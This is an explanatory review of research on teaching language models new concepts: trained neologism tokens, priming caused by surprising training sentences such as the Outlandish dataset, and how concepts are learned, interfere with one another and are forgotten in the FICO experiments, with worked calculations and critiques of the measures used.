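In an early, informal experiment, researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers. Gemma falsely replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed "no", "lack", "absence" and similar words. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, an account of the work for general readers, the researchers first took this for a negative result.

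Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma for "a lack answer". Its answers shortened from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 per cent of the way to the length of the training answers. Its tiramisu recipe ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request cut the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had not been trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that seems to people unrelated to the trained word but has much the same effect on a model.

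Part of the effect may come from the form of the request. Asking Gemma for an "accurate" answer cut its average answer from 787 words to 597, so a fair test of "lack" would compare it with a list of random words. Both models come from Google, and other companies' models may not share the synonym.

Even so, the example is a warning against judging a model's account of what it learned by how sensible it sounds. The first synonym Gemma gave for its long-answer word was "detailed", which sounds right, but asking for a "detailed" answer made its answers slightly shorter. A human reviewer would probably have kept "detailed" and thrown out "lack", and been wrong both times. Gemma's explanation of "lack" was also false even though the word worked, so a plug-in test can support a description as an instruction without supporting it as an explanation. It is still unknown when self-verbalization can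 be expected to work. (Researchers can also look for what a model learned by comparing it with its earlier version, as a later section describes.)

### Why this is a clean control

A model looks up an embedding only when that token is in the text, so training the new word cannot change the output for any prompt x that leaves the word out:

p_after(next token | x) = p_before(next token | x)

This equality is exact and holds for every prompt without the word, including untested ones, so side effects can occur only when the word is used. It isn't guaranteed with LoRA, whose correction applies to every prompt while it is switched on. In the Mistral experiment, LoRA also required training 3.4 million numbers, compared with 4,096 for the new word.

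The guarantee holds only if the model cannot write the new word. If it can, each old word becomes slightly less likely, as "duck" and "turtle" did when "plimmet" joined the list. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim avoided this by setting the new word's logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero. The guarantee also fails if the rest of the model is trained along with the word. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* and found that similar contexts could trigger the associated behaviour without the word.

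Because the rest of the model stays fixed, researchers can see how much of the learning depends on the sentence in which the new word appeared. For five of the seven concepts, Hewitt and colleagues compared the training request with other wordings. The new words closed 101 per cent of the gap when used in the original request, 75 per cent when used in other wordings and 52 per cent when a prompt combined two of them. Training on sixteen wordings, six of them negated, raised the last two figures to 96 and 76 per cent. So the words trained on a single request had depended partly on its wording. To combine behaviours, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, trained a separate token to mean "and", which also worked for pairs of behaviours it had not been trained on and for sets of three.

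### What one vector cannot do

A new embedding can only trigger computations that the frozen network already performs. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained one token on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a 35-page article about the Austral Tower, a fictional landmark in Montevideo. With the first token, Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about the Eiffel Tower accurately. With the second, it wrote plausibly about a famous tower in Montevideo but kept inventing names, dates and heights. The test used only ten prompts for each tower, but it suggests that the Eiffel token mostly retrieved knowledge already in the weights.

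Earlier work, some of it by Sastre and Rosá, had shown that a single trained vector can make a frozen model reproduce a long passage word for word, so the vector isn't simply too small to hold the facts. The difficulty seems to be storing them in a form that the model can use to answer questions. A plimmet token trained in this way might well convey that a plimmet is an otter-like animal that lays eggs, but it would be a poor way to store the number of eggs.

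They found a similar limit with a token trained on definitions of hallucination, the tendency of models to make up answers. Telling Llama not to produce it cut made-up answers on a set of quiz questions from 28.7 to 21.9 per cent. Correct answers also fell, from 25.1 to 17.6 per cent, because Llama more often declined to answer. The token made Llama more cautious but no better at telling which answers were wrong.

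Skills are more promising. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) taught a small model to sort, reverse and otherwise transform strings of digits, then froze it and added words for two new operations. One shifted the digits to the right. The other wrote 0 for odd digits and 1 for even ones, the opposite of an operation the model had already learned. Each word consisted of several trained tokens, and five were enough for near-perfect accuracy on the kinds of combination used in training. When the new operation was combined with a familiar one left out of its training, accuracy rose with the number of tokens up to about 20 and then fell, presumably because the longer words overfitted their training examples. The two words also worked together, although they had been trained separately.

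Trained embeddings can also grow far longer than those of ordinary words, so it is unclear how the model will treat them in unfamiliar sentences. Hewitt and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for any length above 1. Prompts with one new word then worked somewhat better, but for prompts with two, the share of the gap closed fell from 76 per cent to 54 per cent.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry blocked their models from writing the new words, though the models could still read them. A model might therefore give flattering answers on request but be unable to label someone else's answer ~flattery. When the researchers removed the block, Mistral sometimes produced made-up words such as "poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy to understand. They suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new word, which had never appeared in a training answer.

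In later work, models write the new word in their answers. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, train a second vector that gives the new word its logit, again with the rest of the model frozen. In some of their examples, the model must name the distinctive behaviour in an answer, and the correct reply is the new word. In others, it must say whether an answer contains the behaviour. They also limit the length of both vectors to that of a typical word's vector in the same model, rather than to 1. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026), a small model with trained tokens for "wug" and "wugs" could write both. It continued "There is one wug on the left and two small" with "wugs", and wrote "wug" when "two" was changed to "one".

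## One surprising sentence and the unrelated answers it changes

Unlike training a single new token, ordinary training can change a model's answer to any prompt. Sun and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that very little text can cause such side effects. They trained a model on a nonsensical passage about hurricanes whose last sentence linked joy with the colour vermilion. The model then gave vermilion as the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water. It described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

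They named this effect priming, after a finding in psychology that exposure to one thing can change how a person responds to a related thing soon afterwards.

### From plain facts to shuffled words

The vermilion passage comes from Outlandish, a dataset of 1,320 short texts that Sun and colleagues produced with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each text ends in one of twelve keywords, three for each of four themes: colours (mauve, vermilion, purple), places (Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada), jobs (nutritionist, electrician, teacher) and foods (ramen, haggis, spaghetti).

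Every keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of eleven categories that range from plain facts to words in random order. One text near the factual end correctly states that most American states require teachers to have a bachelor's degree. In another, much closer to the random end, a compass measures the temperature of a geyser, and its needle settles in the direction of the nearest haggis. The categories in between include dull stories, rambling ones, made-up discoveries and a friend's tall tales. This range let the researchers vary the kind of text while keeping the keyword the same.

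Sun and colleagues trained the models on batches of eight examples and replaced one of the eight with an Outlandish text. They did this for 20 batches in a row when the other examples were instructions with answers, and for 40 when they were Wikipedia passages, then tested the model. Each text had its own run, so covering the dataset once took 1,320 runs. They used two sizes of Google's PaLM-2, an instruction-tuned version called FLAN, and the open-weight models Gemma-2b and Llama-7b. To save compute, they ran several follow-up tests on only four keywords: vermilion, electrician, Tajikistan and haggis.

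### Two ratios

Sun and colleagues measured learning by how much more likely the keyword became at the end of its own text:

memorization score = P_after(keyword | its own text) / P_before(keyword | its own text)

For priming, they used test prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is", and averaged the same kind of ratio over them:

priming score = average over prompts of [P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)]

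Suppose the probability of "vermilion" after the sand prompt rose from 0.01 to 1 per cent. The ratio is 100, but the model still gives some other answer 99 times out of 100. A word that rose from 0.5 to 50 per cent would have the same ratio and would appear in half the answers. A word that started at 10 per cent could not have a ratio above 10, because its probability cannot exceed 100 per cent.

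The average can also mislead. If nine prompts don't change and the tenth shows a thousandfold increase, the priming score is about 101, nearly the same as if all ten had shown a hundredfold increase.

Sun and colleagues partly dealt with this by having the model write the next ten tokens and counting how often the keyword appeared. It appeared more often when the priming score was higher, and for some prompts it replaced an answer the model had previously given with high confidence. But both measures count only the keyword, so a model that started calling everything scarlet after a lesson about vermilion would show no priming.

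### The threshold at one in a thousand

The researchers tested eight properties of a text to see which could predict, before training, how much priming it would cause. These included the text's length, its readability, the model's average error over the whole text, and the entropy of the model's prediction at the keyword (how widely it spreads probability over possible words). The best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword in that text. The lower this probability, the more priming the text caused.

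Texts caused priming when their keyword's probability was below about one in a thousand, and very little priming when it was above that. The pattern held for both sizes of PaLM-2, for FLAN, Gemma and Llama, and for both kinds of training.

The ceiling on the ratio can't explain this result. All 110 texts for "vermilion" are tested on the same prompts, with the same starting probabilities for the word, so only the texts differ. The threshold also concerns how much a sentence's last word surprises the model, which can be high or low whether the sentence is true or false.

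A developer could therefore screen texts by running the model over them once before training. This would identify the risky texts, but not which old answers they will change. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) examines which of a model's correct answers change, and links the errors to how popular the knowledge is.

### How little it takes, and how far it spreads

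Sun and colleagues varied the gap between appearances of the text from one batch to 50, and surprise still predicted priming. When the text appeared once every 20 batches, it was only one training example in 160, yet the relationship was already clear after three appearances.

Putting the text in the prompt had a much smaller effect. The researchers introduced it as a strange but true story and asked the model to continue from the test prompts. The link between surprise and priming was far weaker, though still visible for some keywords, such as "electrician".

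Priming was also much weaker outside the theme. After a lesson about vermilion, the word's probability rose in prompts about countries or jobs, but far less than in prompts about colours. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern for wrong answers. Training on unfamiliar facts caused errors mainly about the same type of knowledge, but also some about other types. Priming can also help auditors, because a topic that a model mentions too often may be a clue to its training, as a later section describes.

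In one test, the researchers trained a model on two texts at once, with keywords from different themes, a colour and a job. Each text caused about as much priming as it did alone. Two colours would have made a harder test if related concepts interfere most.

### Why surprise might spread

One natural explanation is that learning a surprising word requires a larger change. Sun and colleagues point out that memorizing a text may mean raising its keyword's probability from 0.001 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, while an expected word may start at 10 per cent. If part of each change carries over to related prompts, the answers to those prompts will change more when the keyword starts out less likely.

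To see how this could work, suppose that training raises the keyword's probability to 90 per cent in its own text. If the other logits stay the same, a word's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise by exactly as much as its logit. Suppose also that the keyword's logit rises 0.3 times as much after a colour prompt, where 0.3 corresponds to the overlap between the otter and the plimmet.

| Keyword's probability before training | Rise in log-odds in its own text | Rise in the colour prompt | Keyword's odds in the colour prompt multiplied by |
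| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 4.4 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 9.1 | 2.7 | 15 |
| 0.001% | 13.7 | 4.1 | 61 |

For a word that is still rare in the colour prompt, the last column nearly equals the priming score. So this explanation gets the direction right, but the score climbs steadily, with no threshold at 0.1 per cent.

It also predicts that the texts with the largest gains in memorization should cause the most priming. Sun and colleagues found that over the first five training steps, memorization and priming rose together in PaLM-2 but not in Gemma or Llama. FLAN also differed significantly from PaLM-2, although the two have the same architecture, so a model's earlier training seems to matter. In the other models, the overlap may vary so much from text to text that it hides the connection, but that is a guess. Sun and colleagues say they still don't know the mechanism.

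*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* supports the overlap part of the explanation. In its experiment, a model learned that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. After 10,000 such facts, accuracy on old facts had fallen by 10.3 percentage points with the realistic names and by 2.1 with the codes. Two other kinds of name caused losses between these, with the larger loss for the kind more similar to real cities. In the paper's mathematical account, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two places. This is close to priming, but the experiment measured how many old answers were lost, not how often the new answer appeared.

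A model might instead learn a general tendency to give false answers. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) studied training a model on false answers to make it forget the true ones, and found more made-up answers on unrelated tasks. This tendency could add to the damage from the stranger Outlandish texts, but it wouldn't explain why the false answer is so often "vermilion", or why the effect is strongest for colours.

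### Breaking the surprise into steps

If low probability causes priming, making the keyword more predictable should reduce priming. Sun and colleagues tested this on the four texts that caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 texts in all. They asked Gemini to keep each text's content but lead up to the keyword with explanations and a closely related word. One text contained the claim that a ripe banana is vermilion. In the new version, the banana is not its typical yellow but "a bright red-orange color, more accurately described as vermilion".

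This rewriting is called the stepping-stone method. The word "red-orange" comes first and makes "vermilion" much easier for the model to predict. The rewriting cut the priming score by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM-2 and 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama, and the models still memorized the original text.

Picking the worst texts creates a statistical problem, since extreme scores tend to be less extreme on a second try. But the researchers also tried ordinary paraphrases and texts that spelled out the claim's consequences, and both reduced priming less than the stepping stones did. So the stepping stones probably caused some of the reduction.

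Their contribution is less certain. Suppose that "vermilion" had a probability of 0.001 per cent in the original sentence. In the rewritten sentence, suppose that "red-orange" has a probability of 0.1 per cent and "vermilion", which comes after it, has 1 per cent. By the table's calculation, the odds of "vermilion" in a colour prompt would rise about 8-fold instead of 61-fold, but the odds of "red-orange" would rise 15-fold. The priming score counts only "vermilion", so it would show a large improvement even if the model had started to describe sand as red-orange. Sun and colleagues suggest that future versions of the score could include synonyms and related words.

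### Discarding the largest changes

The other remedy came from an unexpected result. Researchers who want to simplify an update to a model usually keep the largest weight changes and discard the rest. Sun and colleagues found that the model retained both the text and the priming when they kept only the largest 15 per cent of changes, but showed less priming when they kept only the next largest 15 per cent.

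They therefore tried the reverse of the usual method. After training, they undid the largest 8 per cent of the weight changes and kept the rest. Priming fell sharply in every model, while memorization stayed largely intact. Undoing only 4 per cent had a mild effect.

| Model | Median cut in priming, stepping stones | Median cut in priming, largest 8% of changes undone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM-2 | 75% | 96% |
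| Gemma-2b | 50% | about 70% |
| Llama-7b | 50% | about 50% |

Sun and colleagues summarize the range of cuts as 50 to 95 per cent. A 50 per cent cut turns a hundredfold increase into a fiftyfold one, so in the sand example "vermilion" would still rise from 0.01 to 0.5 per cent. A 96 per cent cut would leave it at 0.04 per cent.

Neither remedy seemed to do much harm. The models still produced the keyword at the end of the training text, and undoing the largest changes did not make PaLM-2 worse at predicting the next word in Wikipedia. But a high memorization score doesn't show that a model can use what it has learned, for example to answer which colour goes with joy. Stepping stones also require another capable model to rewrite the training texts.

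The scores could look like this even if priming and memorization depended on the same weight changes, so they don't establish that the largest changes produce the priming and the smaller ones store the memory. Suppose that undoing the largest changes lowers the keyword's log-odds by 3 everywhere. In its own text, a keyword at 99.9 per cent would fall only to 98 per cent, and the memorization score would hardly move. In the sand prompt, it would fall from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent, a 95 per cent cut in priming. A useful check would be to shrink all the weight changes by the same factor and see whether that reduces priming as much while preserving memorization.

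The experiment with invented cities gives some reason to think it wouldn't. A penalty on the size of the weight changes left forgetting near 10 points, unless it was strong enough to also impair the learning of new facts. A penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities worked much better. In the same paper's main experiment, with real facts, it reduced forgetting from about 15 points to 2.

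Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found independently that a model doesn't need many of the largest changes that fine-tuning makes to its weights. They trained Llama-3-8B on 1,920 questions about facts it didn't know, then reset the weights that had changed most to the values they had before training. Restoring 20 per cent of the weights raised accuracy on test questions from 45 to 55 per cent, but restoring 60 per cent reduced it to 1.5 per cent. The amount they could safely restore depended on the training data, and with some sets of questions accuracy had already collapsed when they restored 40 per cent.

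Sun and colleagues see a possible connection with privacy research, where developers limit how far any one training example can change a model. The same limit might stop one strange sentence from affecting so many answers.

### Would a newer model do the same?

The models in the Outlandish study date from 2023 and 2024, and the two open-weight ones are small. The batches were also tiny, so in the main runs a single text made up an eighth of the examples at every step. In a batch of a thousand ordinary examples, one odd sentence would have much less influence. The spaced runs partly address this concern, but not for the most capable models of 2026. Later studies have examined related effects but have not repeated the Outlandish runs on those models.

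*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides the best evidence that surprise still matters in larger models. Diao, Yang and colleagues studied models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and looked for "confident conflicts", which are words in the training data that the model gave a low probability while giving a different word a high one. When they left the most extreme conflicts out of the training loss, the usual drop in general ability almost disappeared.

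Their method gives these words less weight instead of deleting them. It multiplies the loss at each token by the entropy of the model's 20 most likely predictions, scaled so that 20 equally likely words give a weight of 1. If the model puts 99 per cent on one word and divides the rest equally among the other 19, the weight is about 0.03. Ordinary training on mathematics lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on general tests from 84.8 to 81.6. With the weighting, the score fell only to 83.7, and the model improved almost as much at mathematics.

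This trade-off is worthwhile when the surprising words are incidental to what the model should learn, as they may be in worked solutions to maths problems. But when a developer wants to correct a model's confident mistake, the surprising word is the correction, and training would ignore it. Stepping stones at least keep the new fact in the training data.

Diao and colleagues also measured general ability rather than priming. They argue that low probability alone doesn't identify the harmful words, because a word may have low probability only because the model's prediction is spread over many words, which is what high entropy means. Sun and colleagues found that the keyword's probability predicted priming better than entropy did, but they correlated each measure with priming separately. Future work could test whether the two together predict priming better than probability alone.

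The Outlandish runs also repeat one text word for word, and this repetition may matter as well as the surprise. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) tested whether models adjust a general rule to its context, for instance by expecting an airplane with broken engines to be slower. Models of every size they tried, up to 32 billion parameters, had difficulty with this. The researchers then trained a small model from scratch on children's stories that included invented categories, such as fast things called "pezzdens". Repeating the rule word for word made the model less sensitive to context, while a mixture of plain statements, examples, exceptions and explanations made it more sensitive.

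## A thousand invented concepts: learning, interference and forgetting

Each Outlandish text taught one odd association. To find out why a model keeps some concepts and loses others, researchers have to teach it many concepts in the same way and follow each one. Yao and colleagues did this with FICO (for "fictional concepts"), a dataset of 1,000 concepts. Half are concrete, like "dog", and half are abstract, like "love".

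The facts come from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday knowledge such as "dogs can run". Yao and colleagues kept the facts but had GPT-5 invent a new name for each concept. Templates such as "{concept} has the ability to" turn each fact into a sentence with the answer at the end. In the test, the model completes sentences made from other templates, so memorizing the training sentences isn't enough.

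If a model completes "A dog has the ability to" with "run" after training, it may have known the answer before training. If the concept has an invented name instead, the model can only have learned the link between the name and the answer from the training. The facts still fit together as they do in the real world, whereas randomly chosen properties would not.

The design doesn't make the whole concept new, though. Suppose FICO's name for a dog is "brellik". A model that reads that brelliks bark, have fur and live in kennels might recognize the dog, and would then only need to learn a new name for a concept it already has. In this respect a brellik is more like McClelland's cardinal, a robin under another name, than like a plimmet.

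### One concept through two stages

The model trains in two stages, first on FICO and then on biographies of invented people, which have nothing to do with the concepts. Yao and colleagues mainly used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with about 0.7 billion parameters (weights), and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They later repeated the main tests on Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B.

They measure learning and forgetting by the logit of the right answer. If z₀ is that logit before training, z₁ its value after the first stage and z₂ its value after the second, then

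learning = z₁ − z₀

forgetting = z₁ − z₂

and a concept's score is the average over its facts. With made-up numbers, the brellik might go through the two stages like this:

| Fact | Before training (z₀) | After FICO (z₁) | After the biographies (z₂) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| can run | 2 | 14 | 5 |
| has fur | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| is a pet | 3 | 16 | 7 |
| Average | 3 | 14 | 5 |

Its learning score is 11 and its forgetting score is 9. Because only differences between logits affect a model's probabilities, Yao and colleagues repeated the analysis with log probabilities and found the same patterns.

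### Are well-learned concepts more fragile?

Concepts differed widely in how much the model learned and forgot, and those that gained the most in the first stage tended to lose the most in the second. Yao and colleagues infer a trade-off in which strongly learned concepts are less stable.

But both scores include z₁. A second concept that also started at 3 and ended at 5, but only reached 9 in between, would have a learning score of 6 and a forgetting score of 4, compared with the brellik's 11 and 9. The brellik would have the higher forgetting score, although the model ends with the same logit for both. Even if z₀, z₁ and z₂ were independent and had equal variance, learning and forgetting would have a correlation of about 0.5.

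The best-learned fifth of the concepts had an average logit of 21.27 after the first stage and lost an average of 20.95 in the second. Yao and colleagues take the range of losses within this group, from 14 to 26, as a sign that the link reflects how the model encodes concepts. A simpler reading is that training on the biographies erased nearly all of the gain, so concepts with higher logits after the first stage lost more.

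Other work also suggests that strong learning doesn't have to cause heavy forgetting. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B an invented fact, then ten others. The model answered 8 to 9 per cent of questions about the first fact correctly when they taught the later facts by repeating one statement, and 44 to 48 per cent when they used varied examples. How they taught the first fact made no clear difference. The study compared teaching methods rather than how well each fact was learned, but it suggests that whether a model retains a concept depends heavily on what it learns next.

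How much a model forgets also depends on its spare capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained tiny models on English and then on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text they had generated themselves. A model with spare capacity improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. A model that had already been trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter was close to its capacity and could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. Among models that began equally good at English, larger ones forgot less.

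### From a concept to a circuit

Yao and colleagues also examined whether a model's internal workings reflect how well it learns and retains a concept. They treat the model as a network whose nodes are components such as attention heads, and whose edges carry one component's output to another. A concept circuit is meant to be the smallest part of this network that can still produce the right answers about the concept.

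To find it, they score every edge with a method called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, explain it with a pair of prompts, "The book on the table" and "The books on the table". The first calls for a singular verb and the second for a plural one. The output measure M is the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural ones. As the input moves in small steps from the second prompt to the first, each activation on an edge gets a score:

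score = (total change in the activation) × (average effect on M of a small rise in the activation)

Suppose an activation goes from 2 to 5, and at three points along the way its effect on M is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 per unit. The average effect is 0.3 and the activation changes by 3, so its score is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. An edge's score is the sum of the scores of all the activations it carries.

The researchers then keep the edges with the largest scores, positive or negative, and hold all the others at their values for the second prompt. Yao and colleagues keep enough edges to preserve at least 70 per cent of the full model's performance on the concept. (Taking the top-scoring edges doesn't guarantee the smallest possible circuit, because edges can matter in combination.)

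They describe the shape of each circuit with four measures:

- Density is the share of possible edges that are present.
- Global efficiency is the average, over all pairs of nodes, of 1 divided by the number of steps between them.
- The k-core number shows how deep in a tightly connected core a node sits. A node has a core number of 2 if it survives when one repeatedly removes every node with fewer than two connections, but not when the limit is three.
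- Eigenvector centrality is high for nodes connected to other well-connected nodes. Yao and colleagues use its standard deviation, which is large when a few hubs dominate.

For networks of only four nodes, and ignoring the direction of the edges, the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | One hub joined to three others | A ring | Every node joined to every other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Density | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
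| Global efficiency | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Average k-core number | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Spread of centrality | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

### What the shape of a circuit predicts

All four measures were higher for concepts that the model learned more and for concepts that it forgot more. The next table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated. In each cell, the first number is for learning and the second is for forgetting.

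| Measure | GPT-2 Large | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Density | 0.45, 0.46 | 0.40, 0.41 | 0.33, 0.42 | 0.35, 0.39 |
| k-core | 0.45, 0.46 | 0.38, 0.38 | 0.32, 0.41 | 0.35, 0.39 |
| Spread of centrality | 0.44, 0.45 | 0.16, 0.18 | 0.33, 0.39 | 0.15, 0.18 |
| Global efficiency | 0.41, 0.43 | 0.33, 0.37 | 0.29, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.21 |

These correlations are modest. Squaring 0.45 gives about 0.2, so density accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how GPT-2 Large's concepts rank for learning, and an eighth in Llama-3.1-8B. But chance is an unlikely explanation, because random graphs with the same number of edges gave correlations close to zero. That result also suggests that circuit size isn't what matters. Raising the threshold from 70 to 80 per cent left most of the correlations for GPT-2 Large about as strong, though the one for hubs fell to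 about 0.33.

Yao and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which dense, hub-centred circuits help a model learn a concept but tie it to other knowledge, so later training disrupts it more easily. The problem with z₁ also applies here, because a measure that simply tracked the logit after the first stage would correlate with both learning and forgetting to a similar degree, as these measures do.

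The definition of a circuit adds to the problem. Yao and colleagues choose a circuit's edges by their effect on the right answer and stop when the circuit reproduces enough of the model's performance. When the model has learned a concept well, the circuit has more performance to reproduce, and that alone might change its shape. Comparing concepts that finished the first stage with the same logit would be more informative.

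One of their tests counts lost answers instead of using logit differences. They taught GPT-2 Large recent real-world facts from a dataset called AntiLeak, then trained it on the biographies. Its score on four-option questions fell from 92.2 to 40.0 per cent. They divided the concepts it had originally answered correctly into fifths by the spread of centrality in each concept's circuit before the biography training. The share of answers lost fell steadily from 67.6 per cent in the first fifth to 50.9 per cent in the last, so the circuits did predict forgetting to some extent. But if the fifths run from low to high, as is usual, concepts with hub-centred circuits lost fewer answers, the opposite of the pattern in the logits.

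Yao and colleagues replayed some of the AntiLeak facts during the biography stage, choosing the concepts with the densest circuits. Replaying 1 per cent of the concepts this way raised accuracy on the old facts from 1.9 to 22.5 per cent, compared with 11.8 per cent for a random choice and 15.2 per cent for a choice based on gradient size. When they replayed 50 per cent, the advantage over a random choice shrank to four points. An alternative, ranking concepts by their logit after the first stage, would take less computation because it doesn't require finding circuits.

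EAP-IG may also find a different circuit when given different prompts for the same task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled the prompts for three standard language tasks and reran the search. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared only 56 per cent of the edges found in either. They tentatively suggest 80 per cent as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Llama-3.2-1B's circuits varied more than those of the smaller GPT-2 model they tested.

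Wu and colleagues found that differently worded templates for the same task can activate circuits with almost no edges in common, but Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing had less effect, with an overlap of 80 per cent. In FICO, the templates depend on the type of relation, so a concept's circuit may partly reflect whether its facts are mostly about abilities, parts or places. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that EAP-IG needs 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as an older method, ACDC, to reproduce a model's behaviour about as well, so a circuit's density depends partly on the search method. Such noise would normally weaken correlations rather than create them, but it makes it hard to explain what happens to any one concept by looking at its circuit.

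### What the biographies do to old answers

During the second stage, the four measures of the old concepts' circuits rose at first, then gradually fell and levelled off. Yao and colleagues suggest that the old circuits first become entangled with the new material and then settle into a weaker form. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (Ou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had earlier described a shift from formation to optimization in circuits for new knowledge.

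Recall of old facts may also change in stages. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small model on two sets of biographies that shared no answers (home towns, employers and so on). They then taught it about new people whose answers all came from the second set's range. Recall of the first set collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined.

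The collapse came from a shift shared by all the old facts, which favoured the new range of answers. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the logits, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline was left. The same three phases appeared when OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, learned random facts about invented people. But when it learned the manufacturers of real products, recall of old facts never recovered, because a product's type is a clue to its maker and the shared shift therefore remained useful.

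FICO's second stage resembles the first of these cases, because biographies of invented people rarely end in "fleas" or "run". If the same thing happens there, a forgetting score depends on when the researchers stop training, and much of the score may be unrelated to the individual concept. The answers may also be hidden rather than erased, which a later section discusses.

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, identify another influence that doesn't depend on a concept's circuit. Each token has an output embedding, the vector the model compares with its final activations to compute the token's logit. At every step, training raises the logit of the token that comes next and lowers all the others in proportion to their probabilities. Training therefore only ever pushes down the logit of a token that never appears in the new data. Each push is tiny, but Adam, the usual training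 algorithm, scales up small pushes that keep going in the same direction.

Han and colleagues trained models mostly on Korean text and measured how much worse they became on their old material. Freezing the output embeddings that received the weakest training signal, mainly those of rare or absent tokens, removed 31 to 51 per cent of the forgetting in five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, without impairing what the models learned. Changing one setting of Adam for the output embeddings alone removed 39 to 68 per cent of the forgetting in seven of eight models with up to 12 billion parameters. Training had damaged the eighth too badly for the change to help.

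The effect was much smaller when the new data were ordinary English instructions, which use most of the old vocabulary. FICO's biographies are in English but have a narrow vocabulary, so their effect is probably in between.

### Similar concepts get in each other's way

In a separate experiment, Yao and colleagues trained the model on each target concept together with 100 others. They chose the others by how similar their embeddings were to the target's in another model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B. The right answers about the target had an average probability of 57.5 per cent when the other concepts were the most similar, 67.2 per cent when they were moderately similar and 75.9 per cent when they were the least similar. All four models did best with the least similar concepts.

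Similar concepts often share answers, as cats and dogs both have fur, and this might have caused the interference. Yao and colleagues therefore reran the experiment on GPT-2 Large with companions that shared no answer words with the target, and gave every group the same mix of relations. Similar companions still lowered the probability by 11.6 percentage points compared with dissimilar ones, about 60 per cent of the original gap, while shared answers helped slightly.

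This is the best-supported of their findings about concepts. It agrees with the experiment on invented place names in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. After a million new facts, the model had lost 39 points of accuracy on old facts if the new names resembled real ones, and at most 4 points if they were random codes. This difference grew with the number of facts.

McClelland's network learned the cardinal easily because only its name was new, whereas related concepts in FICO usually share some facts and differ in others. The model has to learn to tell them apart, which takes extra training steps, as it did with the plimmet and the otter. Longer training might therefore have closed part of the gap in FICO.

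The choice of companions also depends on which concepts have similar Qwen embeddings. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" often have similar embeddings because people use them in the same contexts, but the model being trained may represent them differently.

Yao and colleagues suspect that similar concepts compete for the same edges. The circuits for highly related pairs consistently shared a moderate number of edges, while the circuits for other pairs usually shared fewer. But overlap is weak evidence of shared function. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), the paper that introduced EAP-IG, describes a circuit that contained at least 90 per cent of the nodes in a circuit researchers had found by hand, yet reproduced none of the model's behaviour on the task.

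### Which facts to teach first

Some kinds of knowledge prepared a model for others. Yao and colleagues sorted FICO's facts into five types: categories (a dog is an animal), synonyms and antonyms, parts and wholes, properties and uses, and locations. They trained a model on one type and then on another, and compared it with a model that had trained on the biographies first. The benefit is

transfer = (logit after the related type − logit after the biographies) / |logit after the biographies|

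where both logits are for the right answers about the second type, measured after the model has trained on it. Learning categories first raised the result for synonyms and antonyms by 63.74 per cent. Learning properties and uses first also helped considerably with categories and with synonyms, but the reverse orders helped much less. Knowledge of parts and wholes gained little from most of the other types.

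The figure of 63.74 per cent is the increase in the average logit, for example from 10 to about 16.4, not the increase in the number of correct answers. Adding 10 to every logit wouldn't change the model's probabilities, but the same improvement would then be from 20 to 26.4, an increase of 32 per cent.

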